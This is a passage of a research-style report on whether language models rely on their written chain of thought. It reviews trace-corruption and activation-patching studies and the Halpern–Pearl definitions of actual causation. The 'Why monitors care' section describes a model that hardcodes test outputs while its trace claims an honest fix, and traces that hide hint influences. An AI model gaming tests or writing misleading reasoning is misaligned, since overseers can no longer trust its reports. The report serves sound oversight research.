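# Halpern–Pearl actual causation as a test of chain-of-thought use

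## What does it mean for a model to use its written reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Many such models write out some reasoning before they answer a question, either because the prompt asks for it or because their training has encouraged it. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a trace. Traces tend to raise accuracy on problems with several steps, and they read like an account of how the model reached its answer, but the answer may not depend on them. Researchers usually test whether it does by damaging the trace and checking if the answer changes.

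That test has a weakness that philosophers and lawyers know from other settings. An outcome may still occur after its cause is removed, because something else may produce it instead. In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of "actual causation" (what caused what on a particular occasion) to handle such cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015.

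### How a model writes a trace and then an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again on the slightly longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put this as a rule. If S₀ is the user's question, Sₖ is the text after k steps and M is the model, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where ⊕ means "append". They compare the process to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to the board before each reset. Anything the person will need later has to go on the board. The thinking done inside each ten seconds leaves no mark there, apart from the one word.

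The model generates its answer in the same loop. When it writes the first token of the answer, its input is the question followed by the whole trace. Attention lets the computation at one position in a text draw on all earlier positions, so the answer can draw on the trace, the question, or both.

Suppose a model is asked "What is 3 × 4 + 5?", writes "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17", and then answers 17. It may have copied the 17 from the end of its trace, or it may have worked out 17 from the question, since the sum is easy enough to do without writing anything down. Any computation that carries information from the question to the answer without passing through the trace is a *direct route*, which many papers call a latent shortcut.

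There is decent evidence that models often have begun to form an answer before they write any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained simple classifiers to predict the final yes-or-no answers of five small models from their internal activations at the last token before the trace. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored above 0.98 on two of four tasks for every model. On logical deduction, where a trace helped most, they scored lower, from 0.69 to 0.88. Pushing the activations in the direction the classifier had found often flipped the answer.

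This does not quite show that the push affected the answer directly. The push continued while the model was writing its trace, so it could have changed the answer by changing the text. In some flipped cases it apparently did, because the model invented a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and reasoned from it to the new answer. In others the model wrote true premises and then gave an answer that did not follow from them, which looks much more like an effect that bypassed the text.

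The "trace" could mean only the written tokens, or it could also include the *trace-position states*, the internal activations that the model computes at each token's position and that later positions draw on. Because attention also draws on the question, the state at a word like "so" can hold a partial result that the word does not express.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested how much information the hidden states of trace tokens hold. They copied the state of a single trace token into a second run on the same school-maths problem, where the prompt asked for only the answer. Llama 3.1 8B got 8.7% of the problems right when it answered directly. For 99.5% of the problems, including nearly all those where its written trace had gone wrong, at least one copied state led it to the right answer.

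The 99.5% figure somewhat overstates how reliably copying a state works. It counts a problem as recovered if any one copy succeeds, out of every token in the trace at about half of the model's layers. Average success rates ranged from about 20% in the early layers to 31% in the middle ones. The model could also write new reasoning after the copy, so some successes may occur because the copy prompted it to work through the problem. But when the researchers replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same size, only 20.7% of the copies still worked, so the content of the states matters. The states can carry more than the visible words, but as Levy and colleagues' account makes clear, they are not a separate memory, because the model could recompute everything in them from the question and the text so far.

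### The graph, and setting a variable by hand

The possible lines of influence fit in a small graph:

```
question ───> trace ───> answer
    │                      ^
    └──────────────────────┘
         direct route
```

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses this graph to separate reasoning that runs through the trace from reasoning that bypasses it. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the architecture permits every arrow, but a model may behave on a given task as if it had only some of them. Without an arrow from question to answer, the graph is a chain in which the question affects the answer only through the trace. If the arrow from trace to answer is missing instead, the question is a common cause of both, and the trace has no effect on the answer.

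Arrows show which things depend on which. Structural equations add how. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, such a model consists of variables and an equation for each variable whose value the others determine. The values that come from outside make up the *context*. For the sum above, the context is the three numbers in the question, a = 3, b = 4 and c = 5. If we ignore the direct route for the moment, three equations cover the rest:

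- P = a × b, the product written in the trace
- S = P + c, the total written at the end of the trace
- A = S, the answer

Solving them in order gives P = 12, S = 17 and A = 17. To set a variable by hand, one replaces its equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. Setting P to 13 changes both S and A to 18. The question still contains a 3 and a 4, because the change affects only variables downstream of P. An experimenter does much the same thing by changing "12" to "13" in a trace and letting the model write the rest.

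Under the simplest test of causation, X caused Y if removing X, without intervening on anything else, would have prevented Y. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, notes that this is the standard "but-for" test in law. The written 12 passes the test here, because the answer would not have been 17 without it.

If the direct route is available again, the model can compute the total D = a × b + c from the question alone, and its answer may come from S, from D, or from a mixture of the two. Two patterns then cause problems for the but-for test.

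*Overdetermination* occurs when two events both contribute to an outcome and either alone would have been enough to produce it. For example, the written 17 and the internally computed 17 both feed into the answer, and either would have sufficed.

In *preemption*, one event produces the outcome, and a backup that would otherwise have produced it never operates. For example, a model copies 17 from its trace, and a direct calculation that would have supplied 17 if the trace had gone wrong never runs.

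The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates preemption with two assassins. One shoots the dictator, and the other, who would otherwise have fired, sees her pull the trigger and holds back. The first assassin's shot clearly caused the death, although the dictator would have died without it. The philosopher David Lewis thought overdetermination was a poor test for theories of causation because people have no clear judgement about it. There may likewise be no clear verdict on whether a model with two working routes "used" its trace.

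### Three claims inside the word "faithful"

Papers on this subject mostly ask whether a trace is *faithful*, but that word conflates three claims: that the answer depends on the trace, that the trace reports the computation that produced the answer, and that the trace mentions every influence on the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require all three, plus sound reasoning, before they call a trace a faithful explanation. That is a reasonable standard for an explanation, but a trace can easily meet some of these requirements and not others.

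Levy and colleagues give an example of dependence without accurate reporting. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can compute each one from those before it. Suppose the program adds ten to every number it writes and subtracts ten from every number it reads. It now writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Each step still depends completely on the earlier ones, but anyone who takes the written numbers at face value will misunderstand them. Real models can also report their reasoning inaccurately. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59, in which the model's internal features included something like a lookup table for approximate sums. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits.

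The claim about mentioning every influence comes mostly from experiments with hints. The experimenter adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" to the prompt, picks out the cases where the answer switches to A, and checks whether the trace mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that at least 80% of such traces did not. They also estimated how much of the hint's effect passed through the trace, and found that a hint could affect the answer through a trace that never mentioned it. They would call that trace incomplete and leave open whether it is unfaithful. Part of this dispute is about the word "unfaithful", but whichever word one prefers, a trace that omits an influence may still have affected the answer.

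Mixing the claims can also lead researchers to misinterpret their measurements. Jia and colleagues checked their measures on two models, Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Judges found that Qwen acknowledged an answer-changing hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek in 54.3%, so the researchers treated Qwen as the more faithful model. But DeepSeek ranked higher on one measure of dependence, the shift in a model's answer probabilities when the answer cannot attend to the trace. The researchers concluded that this measure is biased, and they may be right. However, acknowledging hints and depending on the trace are different properties, and a model could well acknowledge hints more often while depending less on its trace.

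From here on, this report considers only dependence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its trace from whether a wrong trace constrains what the model writes next. A model can answer well without a trace and still follow a bad one when it gets one.

### Why monitors care

Whether a model depends on its written reasoning matters most to people who want to supervise models by reading it. Suppose a model asked to fix a program hardcodes the outputs that the visible tests expect, while its trace describes an honest diagnosis of the bug. Jia and colleagues trained models on tasks that encourage this. A monitor reading the trace would think the model had tried to fix the bug properly. If the model could only do the task by working it out in text, the monitor would have access to that work, though it might be hard to read. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*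 (2026) cites earlier studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Many researchers assume that models rely on their traces. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 217 of them based central claims on the trace reflecting the model's computation.

Dependence alone does not make monitoring work. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer for a set of security problems. The jury's grades for one model's analyses matched human grades 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common grade would have matched them 53% of the time. A successful monitor does not prove dependence either. In the paper's other study, a monitor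 correctly identified the answers that a hint had changed, but a rule based only on the final answer did just as well. A trace that plays no part in producing an answer may still agree with it, but there is little reason to count on that agreement in the cases a monitor is meant to catch.

### The puzzle

Monitors want to know whether the answer depends on the trace, and the obvious experiment is to corrupt the trace. Suppose an experimenter changes the 12 to 13 in "3 × 4 = 12" and the model still answers 17. The model may never have used its trace, and may have calculated the answer directly both times. Or it may have copied 17 from the text in the original run, and calculated the answer directly only when the text contained bad arithmetic. Something like this switch does happen. Barez and colleagues describe "silent error correction", in which a model writes, for example, that a triangle's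 hypotenuse is 16, then continues with the correct 13 without mentioning the change.

There can be an arrow from trace to answer even if corrupting the trace leaves the answer unchanged. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models defines it, an arrow requires only that there be *some* setting of the other variables at which changing the trace would change the answer. Corrupting the trace while the direct route runs freely tests one setting, the one where a backup is most likely to hide the effect, so the model can return 17 whether the trace produced the answer in the original run or played no part in it. Bao and colleagues inferred a missing arrow for GPT-3.5 on addition because errors planted in the trace made no significant difference to accuracy. They had some further support, since supplying perfect traces did not help either.

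## What happens when only the written reasoning is corrupted?

A *corrupt-only test* alters the trace and leaves everything else running, including any direct route from the question to the answer. Most experiments on whether models use their reasoning take this form because it requires only the ability to edit text. If the answer changes, the trace had some influence on it. An unchanged answer is ambiguous when the model has a backup route to the answer, although many researchers take it as evidence that the model ignored its reasoning.

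### Truncation, mistakes, filler and paraphrase

The standard versions of the test come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) damaged a 175-billion-parameter model's traces in four ways, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In the truncation test, the model had to answer immediately from a trace cut off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. On algebra word problems, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The model scored 96% on the easiest set without any trace, so there was little for a trace to change.

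Another model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain a mistake, and the original model then wrote the rest. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find the share of the population with four or more. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the trace said 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The ranking of tasks was nearly the same as under truncation.

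The filler test checks whether a trace helps only by giving the model more computation before it answers. Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with strings of dots of various lengths, and accuracy did not rise. Zaman and Srivastava instead use filler to test whether the answer depends on the trace. They replace the whole trace with a single "..." and count the trace as unfaithful if the answer stays the same.

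Paraphrasing tests whether a model hides information in its choice of words. A second model reworded the opening of the trace without seeing the question, and the first model continued from there. Accuracy barely changed, as one would expect if the model uses the content of its trace, so an unchanged result here is evidence that the model uses its trace.

The most quoted finding is that, on seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, too, answers with and without a trace agreed more often when the model was larger or the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues describe this as less faithful reasoning in more capable models.

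The measure behind that finding is seriously limited because it only compares answers given with and without the trace. A model that always gets a sum right either way will score as ignoring its trace, even if it copies every answer from the trace when it has one. Larger models may just have a better backup, meaning that they are better able to answer without the trace. Lanham and colleagues partly anticipate this. They suggest that larger models can often predict the answer already, and they warn that they had no independent way to know what the model was doing internally.

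### The same question when recall is harder

If a backup hides the effect of corrupting a trace, weakening the backup should make the effect appear. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this with translated questions in *The Reliance Hypothesis*. They ran versions of the same four tests on four open models in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. Models have seen far less Yoruba than English, so they should be worse at recalling facts in Yoruba.

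In the mistake test, Resck and colleagues replaced one word of the trace with its antonym. On knowledge questions, this noticeably lowered the probability of the original answer for 4% of items in English and 35% in Yoruba. Among the knowledge questions that a model answered validly in both languages, the mistake changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. On reasoning questions, mostly mathematics, the counts were closer, at 73 and 40. The researchers propose that models rely on their reasoning more often when they cannot recall the answer.

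The pattern matches what a recall route would produce, though the English answers may still have come from the trace before the edit. The low English figure could also arise because the edit changes only one word, so later sentences in the trace may still state the original conclusion. A model that only copied that conclusion would appear to have ignored its reasoning.

Models produced a valid trace and answer for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, so the Yoruba figure may reflect an unusual subset of questions. Within a single language, less confident answers did not depend more on the trace. This is weak evidence against the recall explanation, because the researchers measured confidence with the trace already in place, which is a poor measure of how well the model could have answered without it.

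### One wrong step, and then the model continues

In an experiment reported in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly with at least three steps of reasoning. They corrupted one step, cut off everything after it, and had the model continue from there to see what it wrote next. In a school-maths example, the original step is "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8". In the corrupted version, she buys 7, for a total of 12.

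They then sorted the continuations by what followed. In *error propagation*, the model follows the bad step to a wrong answer, 12 apples. In *self-correction*, it objects that the problem says 3 and recovers. In *silent bypass*, it writes that she has 8 apples and never mentions the 7. The results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, were:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before the edit | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
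|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The raw comparison is a bit unfair, because GSM8K received altered numbers and operations while the other two received false statements in words. To address this, the researchers also put false verbal statements into GSM8K traces, and errors still propagated only 6.5% of the time. Altered numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic propagated 64.5% of the time. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered. The harder a task was for the model, the more an incorrect step influenced the model.

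The 40.9% figure is probably too high, though. Two people checked a sample by hand and found that the software had marked some correct answers wrong on tasks whose answers were words or option letters. In the random part of that sample, they counted errors in 6 of 25 BIG-Bench Hard cases, while the software had counted 11. BIG-Bench Hard still had the highest error rate.

Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar rise, from 12.4% on GSM8K to 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. A DeepSeek model trained specifically for reasoning propagated errors much less, at 5.1% and 16.8%. Results also vary between studies of arithmetic errors. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that such errors reduced accuracy by 18% on average and badly affected smaller models.

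#### Bypass or correction?

The 94.5% bypass rate is based on judgements about how continuations read, and does not directly measure whether models ignore their traces. Claude Haiku, a language model, made many of these judgements, and they depended heavily on its instructions. When the researchers tried four versions of the judge prompt on the continuations that had not propagated the error, the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

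In one example, the corrupted step gives the value of "not(True)" as True. The model continues as if the value were False and gets the right answer without mentioning the contradiction. The main judge prompt counted this silent use of the correct value as self-correction. Under a stricter prompt, which required a visible sign that the model had noticed the error, the same continuation is a bypass. The human annotators agreed with the stricter definition, labelling as bypass 86 of 119 sampled continuations that the study had labelled self-correction.

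Better labelling can establish what the text says, but not whether the model processed the corrupted step. A model could process the false claim, reject it internally, and write only the correct value. There is slight evidence of this on GSM8K, where about 27% of the tokens found only in the corrupted step reappeared in bypassing continuations, compared with 38% in error-propagating ones. Some of this overlap will be coincidence, since the same numbers recur in a maths problem, but it gives little reason to think the model never processed the step. The split between wrong and right final answers is much more reliable, because all four prompts left it unchanged by design and the two annotators always agreed on it.

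#### Can the model still work from the question?

The researchers claim that forced continuation stops the model from re-deriving the answer from the question. They contrast it with a simpler test in which the experimenter shows the model its whole corrupted trace and asks for an answer in a new turn. A new turn does encourage the model to start again, so forced continuation is probably an improvement.

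But the question is still in the model's context, and the model can attend to it from every later position. In the study's own example of self-correction, the model cites what "the problem says". The study attributes the GSM8K result to the model reaching the correct answer without using the corrupted text. If so, the model must be getting the answer from somewhere else, most obviously the question, but possibly also earlier, uncorrupted steps. The high bypass rate therefore depends on the kind of re-derivation that the method is supposed to prevent.

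Forced continuation also adds a complication because the model writes more reasoning after the bad step and may work out the right total there. The answer could then depend entirely on the new text. The researchers use "bypass" to mean that the model bypassed one planted step, but it may still rely heavily on the trace as a whole.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) inverted the first reasoning step of an agent built on GPT-4o. The answer stayed essentially the same for 96% of science questions, 92% of general-knowledge questions and 20% of maths questions. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the paper describes 500 queries in its design and 30 audited traces in its results. It calls the traces "reasoning theater", but it also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and went back to what it already believed. That looks like a backup process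 taking over after the change, which leaves open how the agent reached its original answer.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) has a similar problem. It placed wrong reasoning at the start of the traces of 12 open reasoning models and judged 49.7% of outputs unfaithful. Its definition of faithfulness requires the planted reasoning to change the conclusion of either the later reasoning or the answer, so a model that spots the error, explains it and returns to its original conclusion fails. Most of the failures, however, came from a separate requirement that the reasoning, explanation and answer agree with one another or explain any change. The 49.7% is therefore not the share of answers that were independent of the trace.

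### Edits that imply a single new answer

It is often unclear what a model should answer after a planted error. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate work into the answer. In RiceChem, the model fills in a grading rubric and adds up the marks. In AVeriTeC, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim and then gives a verdict. In TabFact, it writes a query to check a statement against a table. In CRUXEval, it lists the variables in a short Python program line by line and then gives the program's output.

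For example, a function sets y = x + 1 and returns y × 2. When x = 3, y is 4 and the function returns 8. The experimenters change the 4 in the model's execution trace to 7, so a model that follows the trace should answer 14. The model writes only the final value, so it can't write out a correction, but the program stays in the prompt and the model can still compute 8 from it.

If m is the structure the model wrote, y its answer and C the fixed rule, then the model is consistent before the edit when C(m) = y. After the experimenters replace m with m\*, the model gives a new answer y\*, and it is consistent when C(m\*) = y\*. The strictest score is the share of cases that satisfy both equations. Two of the largest of the 12 models scored as follows:

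| Task | Qwen3-235B: before | After | Both | Llama 3.1 70B: before | After | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| TabFact | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| CRUXEval | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The most striking result is Qwen3-235B's on CRUXEval, where its answers matched its own execution traces 74% of the time before the traces were edited and 17% afterward. Only 16% of cases passed both checks. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 26% both before and after. The larger model is much better at running code, but it follows an altered trace less often. A direct route from the program to its output would explain this. It would also mean that the 74% match is very weak evidence that the answers depend on the traces, since the direct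 route and the route through the trace normally give the same answer.

The RiceChem results look quite different, perhaps because it is hard to guess a grade without adding up the rubric. Qwen3-235B's poor AVeriTeC scores may instead come from trouble with the format or the instructions, since its accuracy there was only 0.40 and fell to nearly zero when the prompt told the model to trust the edited checklist.

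Rejecting a trace that contradicts the program may be sensible, so Somov and colleagues tested prompts telling models that someone might have altered the intermediate work and that they should give that work priority. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's strict score on CRUXEval stayed at 0.30, even when the prompt called the altered work "the ultimate truth". Training the model on examples of following edits raised the score to 0.37.

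They had much more success when the model still wrote its rubric, checklist, query or trace but left the last step, calculating the answer, to a tool. In most cases, the gap between the score before the edit and the strict score fell below 0.03. They conclude that much of the original gap came from models struggling to carry out the last step, but that for CRUXEval the tool blocked a shortcut through the code.

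Either could be true, but this experiment cannot separate them, because the tool both takes over the difficult calculation and prevents the model from supplying its own answer. The model only has to copy the edited structure into the tool call. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the starting gap for one model on AVeriTeC is 0.63 in the tool comparison and 0.41 in the main results.

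Accuracy provides better evidence. On CRUXEval, average accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0.30 when the tool had to calculate the answer from the model's trace. Badly formed tool calls may explain some of the drop, but it suggests that in ordinary runs, models sometimes wrote a faulty trace and still got the right output, which would require a way of reaching the answer that doesn't depend on the trace.

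### Changing the activations and keeping the words

An edited word is visible to the model, which may react to the inconsistency. Researchers can instead use *activation patching*, which leaves the words alone and replaces the model's internal states at those positions in the reasoning trace with activations recorded in another run.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared the two methods on the same items. The prompts contain facts about invented names in the form "The r of X is Y". To answer the question, the model must chain two to six of these facts and write down each intermediate name. Because the names are invented, it cannot recall the answers from training.

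For each step, the researchers built a second version of the prompt in which one changed fact leads to a different name. In the text test, they wrote the new name into the original trace and let the model continue. Qwen3-4B switched to the answer implied by the new name in 88.2% of 873 cases. In the activation test, they left the written name unchanged but replaced its activations at the eighth of 36 layers with those from the second version. The model switched to the predicted answer in 76.9% of 851 cases.

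Requiring a particular new answer already guards against one mistake, which is to count any damage to the model as evidence that it used the step. The controls guard against others:

- Inserting the same activations at a random position produced the predicted answer 11.3% of the time, so the place where the model wrote the step matters.
- Patching the underlying fact in the prompt, and letting the model write its whole trace again, did so 83% of the time. The researchers treat this as the most that patching could achieve.
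- Patching after the model had given its answer never changed it, as one would hope.
- Inserting a name from an unrelated problem made the model answer with that name in only 1% to 15% of cases, so the method does not simply force the inserted name into the answer.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates dependence by about 11 percentage points. On matched items, 111 answers changed under text editing but not patching, and 14 changed under patching but not text editing. The gap was widest on the easiest problems, at 20 points for two-step chains.

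The difference is real, but the lower number isn't obviously the more accurate one. Part of the gap may arise because patching doesn't make the full change. Editing a word changes its representation at every layer, while patching at layer 8 leaves the original name in the first seven layers, where later positions can still access it. Text editing also exceeded the supposed ceiling of 83%, so that ceiling is a limit of the patching method, not of the model's dependence on the step.

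Patching can go further wrong when the result is zero. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, took a prompt with reasoning and replaced the activations at the reasoning's positions with activations from a prompt without it. They did this one layer at a time. Let T be the resulting fall in the log-probability of the answer, and R the average fall when they patched the same number of random positions elsewhere. Their mediation index is, in essence,

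(T − R) / (T + R),

with negative values counted as zero. They also set the index to zero when both falls are tiny. If T is 0.6 and R is 0.2, the index is 0.5. If T is 0.5 and R is 0.6, the index is zero, even though disturbing the reasoning clearly hurt the answer.

Qwen3-4B's index, averaged over all layers and 20 questions, was 0.0000. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment, the same model's answers followed a patched step more than three quarters of the time. The tasks differ, so the results need not conflict, and the zero does not show that Qwen3-4B answers without using its reasoning.

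Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low index may indicate a complete bypass of the trace, but does not have to. In the early layers, attention can move information from the trace to other positions. If the experimenter patches the trace's positions at a later layer, after the information has moved, the index is near zero even though the trace affected the answer.

This warning matters less for the very first layers, where little information can have moved yet, and Qwen3-4B scored zero there as well. A more basic explanation is that the model wrote none of the "reasoning" for these questions, which consisted of background facts and sub-questions from the dataset, followed by "Let's think step by step". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the prompt contained that phrase but no reasoning, so the near-zero scores there show at most that the phrase had little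 effect.

### What a second route could explain

A hidden direct route could explain most of the unchanged answers: Gemma's recovery on school maths, the stability of answers to English knowledge questions, and Qwen3-235B's tendency to give a program's true output. In each case the model could plausibly get the answer from the question or from memory, and answers were easier to change on tasks where that was harder. But the experiments provide much stronger evidence that a second route exists than they do about which route produced the answer before the reasoning was corrupted.

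A direct route could not account for answers that changed to the one the edit implied. When a new name leads Qwen3-4B to the predicted destination, or a changed rubric entry lowers a model's grade by one mark, a direct route acting alone would have kept the original answer. These cases pass the but-for test, which is harder to pass when a backup is active. The 64.5% of arithmetic errors that propagated are nearly as convincing, although the study checked only that the final answer was wrong, not that it was the specific wrong answer the error implied.

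The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Somov and colleagues' finding that models generally followed edits that spoiled a correct structure more often than edits that repaired a faulty one. A direct route that tends to find the right answer should have the opposite effect, since its answer would usually match the repaired structure and conflict with the spoiled one. The reason may be that the faulty structures come from harder problems, on which the model also struggles with the final step.

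When corrupting the written reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, corrupting it in other ways won't help much while the direct route from question to answer can still respond. The experimenter also has to control that route, for instance by preventing the answer from attending to the question, and needs a rule for which settings of the route are fair to test.

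## How do the Halpern–Pearl definitions identify a cause?

The Halpern–Pearl definitions keep the but-for test but allow it to be applied with other variables held at chosen values, called a *contingency*. If every contingency were allowed, events that clearly had no effect on the outcome would count as causes. The original (2001), updated (2005) and modified (2015) definitions therefore all restrict contingencies, and they differ only in how they do so.

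None of the definitions has won general agreement. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls the Halpern–Pearl account the most influential one, but says that counterexamples and new proposals keep appearing and that some philosophers have given up looking for a single definition. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses the modified definition because it is the simplest to state and easiest to work with.

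### Models, contexts and interventions

A causal model M consists of a *signature* (U, V, R) and a set of structural equations. U is the set of *exogenous* variables, whose values come from outside the model, V is the set of *endogenous* variables, whose values the equations determine, and R gives the possible values of each variable. The equations consist of a function F_X for each variable X in V, which determines the value of X given the values of the other variables.

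In the earlier example of 3 × 4 + 5, the three numbers in the question are exogenous and make up the context u, while the written product, the written total and the answer are endogenous. The definitions assume that no variable affects itself, even indirectly, so the context determines the value of every endogenous variable.

The standard example is a forest fire. Lightning strikes a dry forest, an arsonist drops a lit match there, and the forest burns down. The endogenous variables are L for lightning, MD for "match dropped" and FF for "forest fire", each with the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The context is (1, 1), meaning that the lightning strikes and the match drops. There are two versions of the story:

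- If the fire needs both, FF = L ∧ MD, where ∧ means "and".
- If either suffices, FF = L ∨ MD, where ∨ means "or".

The fire also needs oxygen, but this model has no variable for it. Halpern and Pearl point out in the 2005 version of *Causes and Explanations* that only endogenous variables can be causes, so oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire here. One might include a variable for oxygen when modeling a fire on Mount Everest, where the air is thin.

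Setting a variable by hand is called an *intervention*. The notation

(M, u) ⊨ [MD ← 0](FF = 1)

means that in model M and context u, setting MD to 0 would still leave a fire. This is true if either event suffices and false if the fire needs both.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, argue that defining causes using a model that already contains causal information is not circular, because the equations describe the results of possible interventions, whatever actually happened. The equation FF = L ∨ MD would still be true on a day with no fire. What caused a particular fire depends on both the equations and what happened that day.

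### The three conditions

Let X = x be the candidate cause and φ the outcome. X can be one variable or several, in which case X = x means that each has its stated value. All three definitions have conditions AC1, AC2 and AC3, and they differ only in AC2.

AC1 requires that the candidate cause and the outcome both happened:

(M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ

AC3 requires the cause to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2. In Halpern and Pearl's example, if dropping a match satisfies AC1 and AC2, then dropping a match and sneezing does too, so AC3 is needed to exclude the sneeze.

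AC2 does most of the work. In the original definition, which Halpern and Pearl published in 2001, it has two parts. One first divides the endogenous variables into two groups. Z contains the candidate cause and the variables through which it may act, and W contains the variables to set by hand. The definition is satisfied if there is some division, some setting w of W and some alternative value x′ of X for which both of these hold:

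- AC2(a): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. With W held at w, changing the candidate cause removes the outcome. (The sign ¬ means "not".)
- AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the actual values. With W held at w and the candidate cause at its actual value, the outcome still occurs, even if one also returns any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

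AC2(a) is a necessity condition that applies the but-for test under a contingency. AC2(b) is a sufficiency condition. It is needed because, besides removing a backup, a contingency can open a route by which the candidate cause would have produced the outcome but did not actually produce it. Returning variables in Z to their actual values exposes such routes.

AC2(b) requires only the outcome to stay the same, so the variables in between may change. Halpern and Pearl show why with a measure that passes if at least one of two people votes for it. Both do, and a machine records a total of 2. To test whether the first vote is a cause, one sets the second to "against". The total falls to 1, but the measure still passes, so AC2(b) holds and the first vote is a cause. If the total had to remain at 2, neither vote would qualify as a cause.

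The 2005 definition strengthens AC2(b) by requiring the outcome to survive any part of the contingency as well as the whole:

- AC2(bᵘ): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

The variables in W but outside W′ then follow their ordinary equations. This matters when a contingency contains two changes, one that would prevent the outcome and another that counteracts the first. The original condition tests the two only together. Halpern and Pearl revised it because the original definition could count loading a gun as a cause of a death even though nobody fired that gun.

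The modified definition replaces both parts of AC2 with one condition:

- AC2(aᵐ): there is a set W of endogenous variables and a value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*] ¬φ, where w\* stands for the actual values of W.

We may hold other variables at their actual values, but may not set them to different ones. This makes a separate sufficiency condition unnecessary. If we return X to its actual value x while holding W fixed, every variable we have set has its actual value, so all the other variables keep their actual values too, and φ holds by AC1. The same is true if we hold only part of W fixed, or also hold any of the variables in Z at their actual values.

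Halpern and Pearl knew in 2001 that freezing other variables at their actual values satisfies AC2(b) automatically. They rejected freezing as a general rule because they thought some causes can be identified only by setting other variables to values they did not actually have. The forest fire was one of their examples.

When a candidate passes, the set W, its values and the alternative value x′ together form a *witness* to its being a cause. Under the original definition, every cause is a single event, as *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) notes, but under the updated and modified definitions a cause can contain several events. Halpern calls each of these events *part* of a cause.

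### The forest fire under all three definitions

The definitions agree when the fire needs both the match and the lightning. L = 1 and MD = 1 are each a cause, because setting either variable to 0 prevents the fire without any contingency. AC3 rules out the pair L = 1 ∧ MD = 1 as a further cause.

If either event suffices, the but-for test finds no single cause. Without the lightning, the match would have started the fire, and vice versa. To test the lightning under the original definition, put MD in W and set it to 0. Then:

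1. With L = 0 and MD = 0, there is no fire, so AC2(a) holds.
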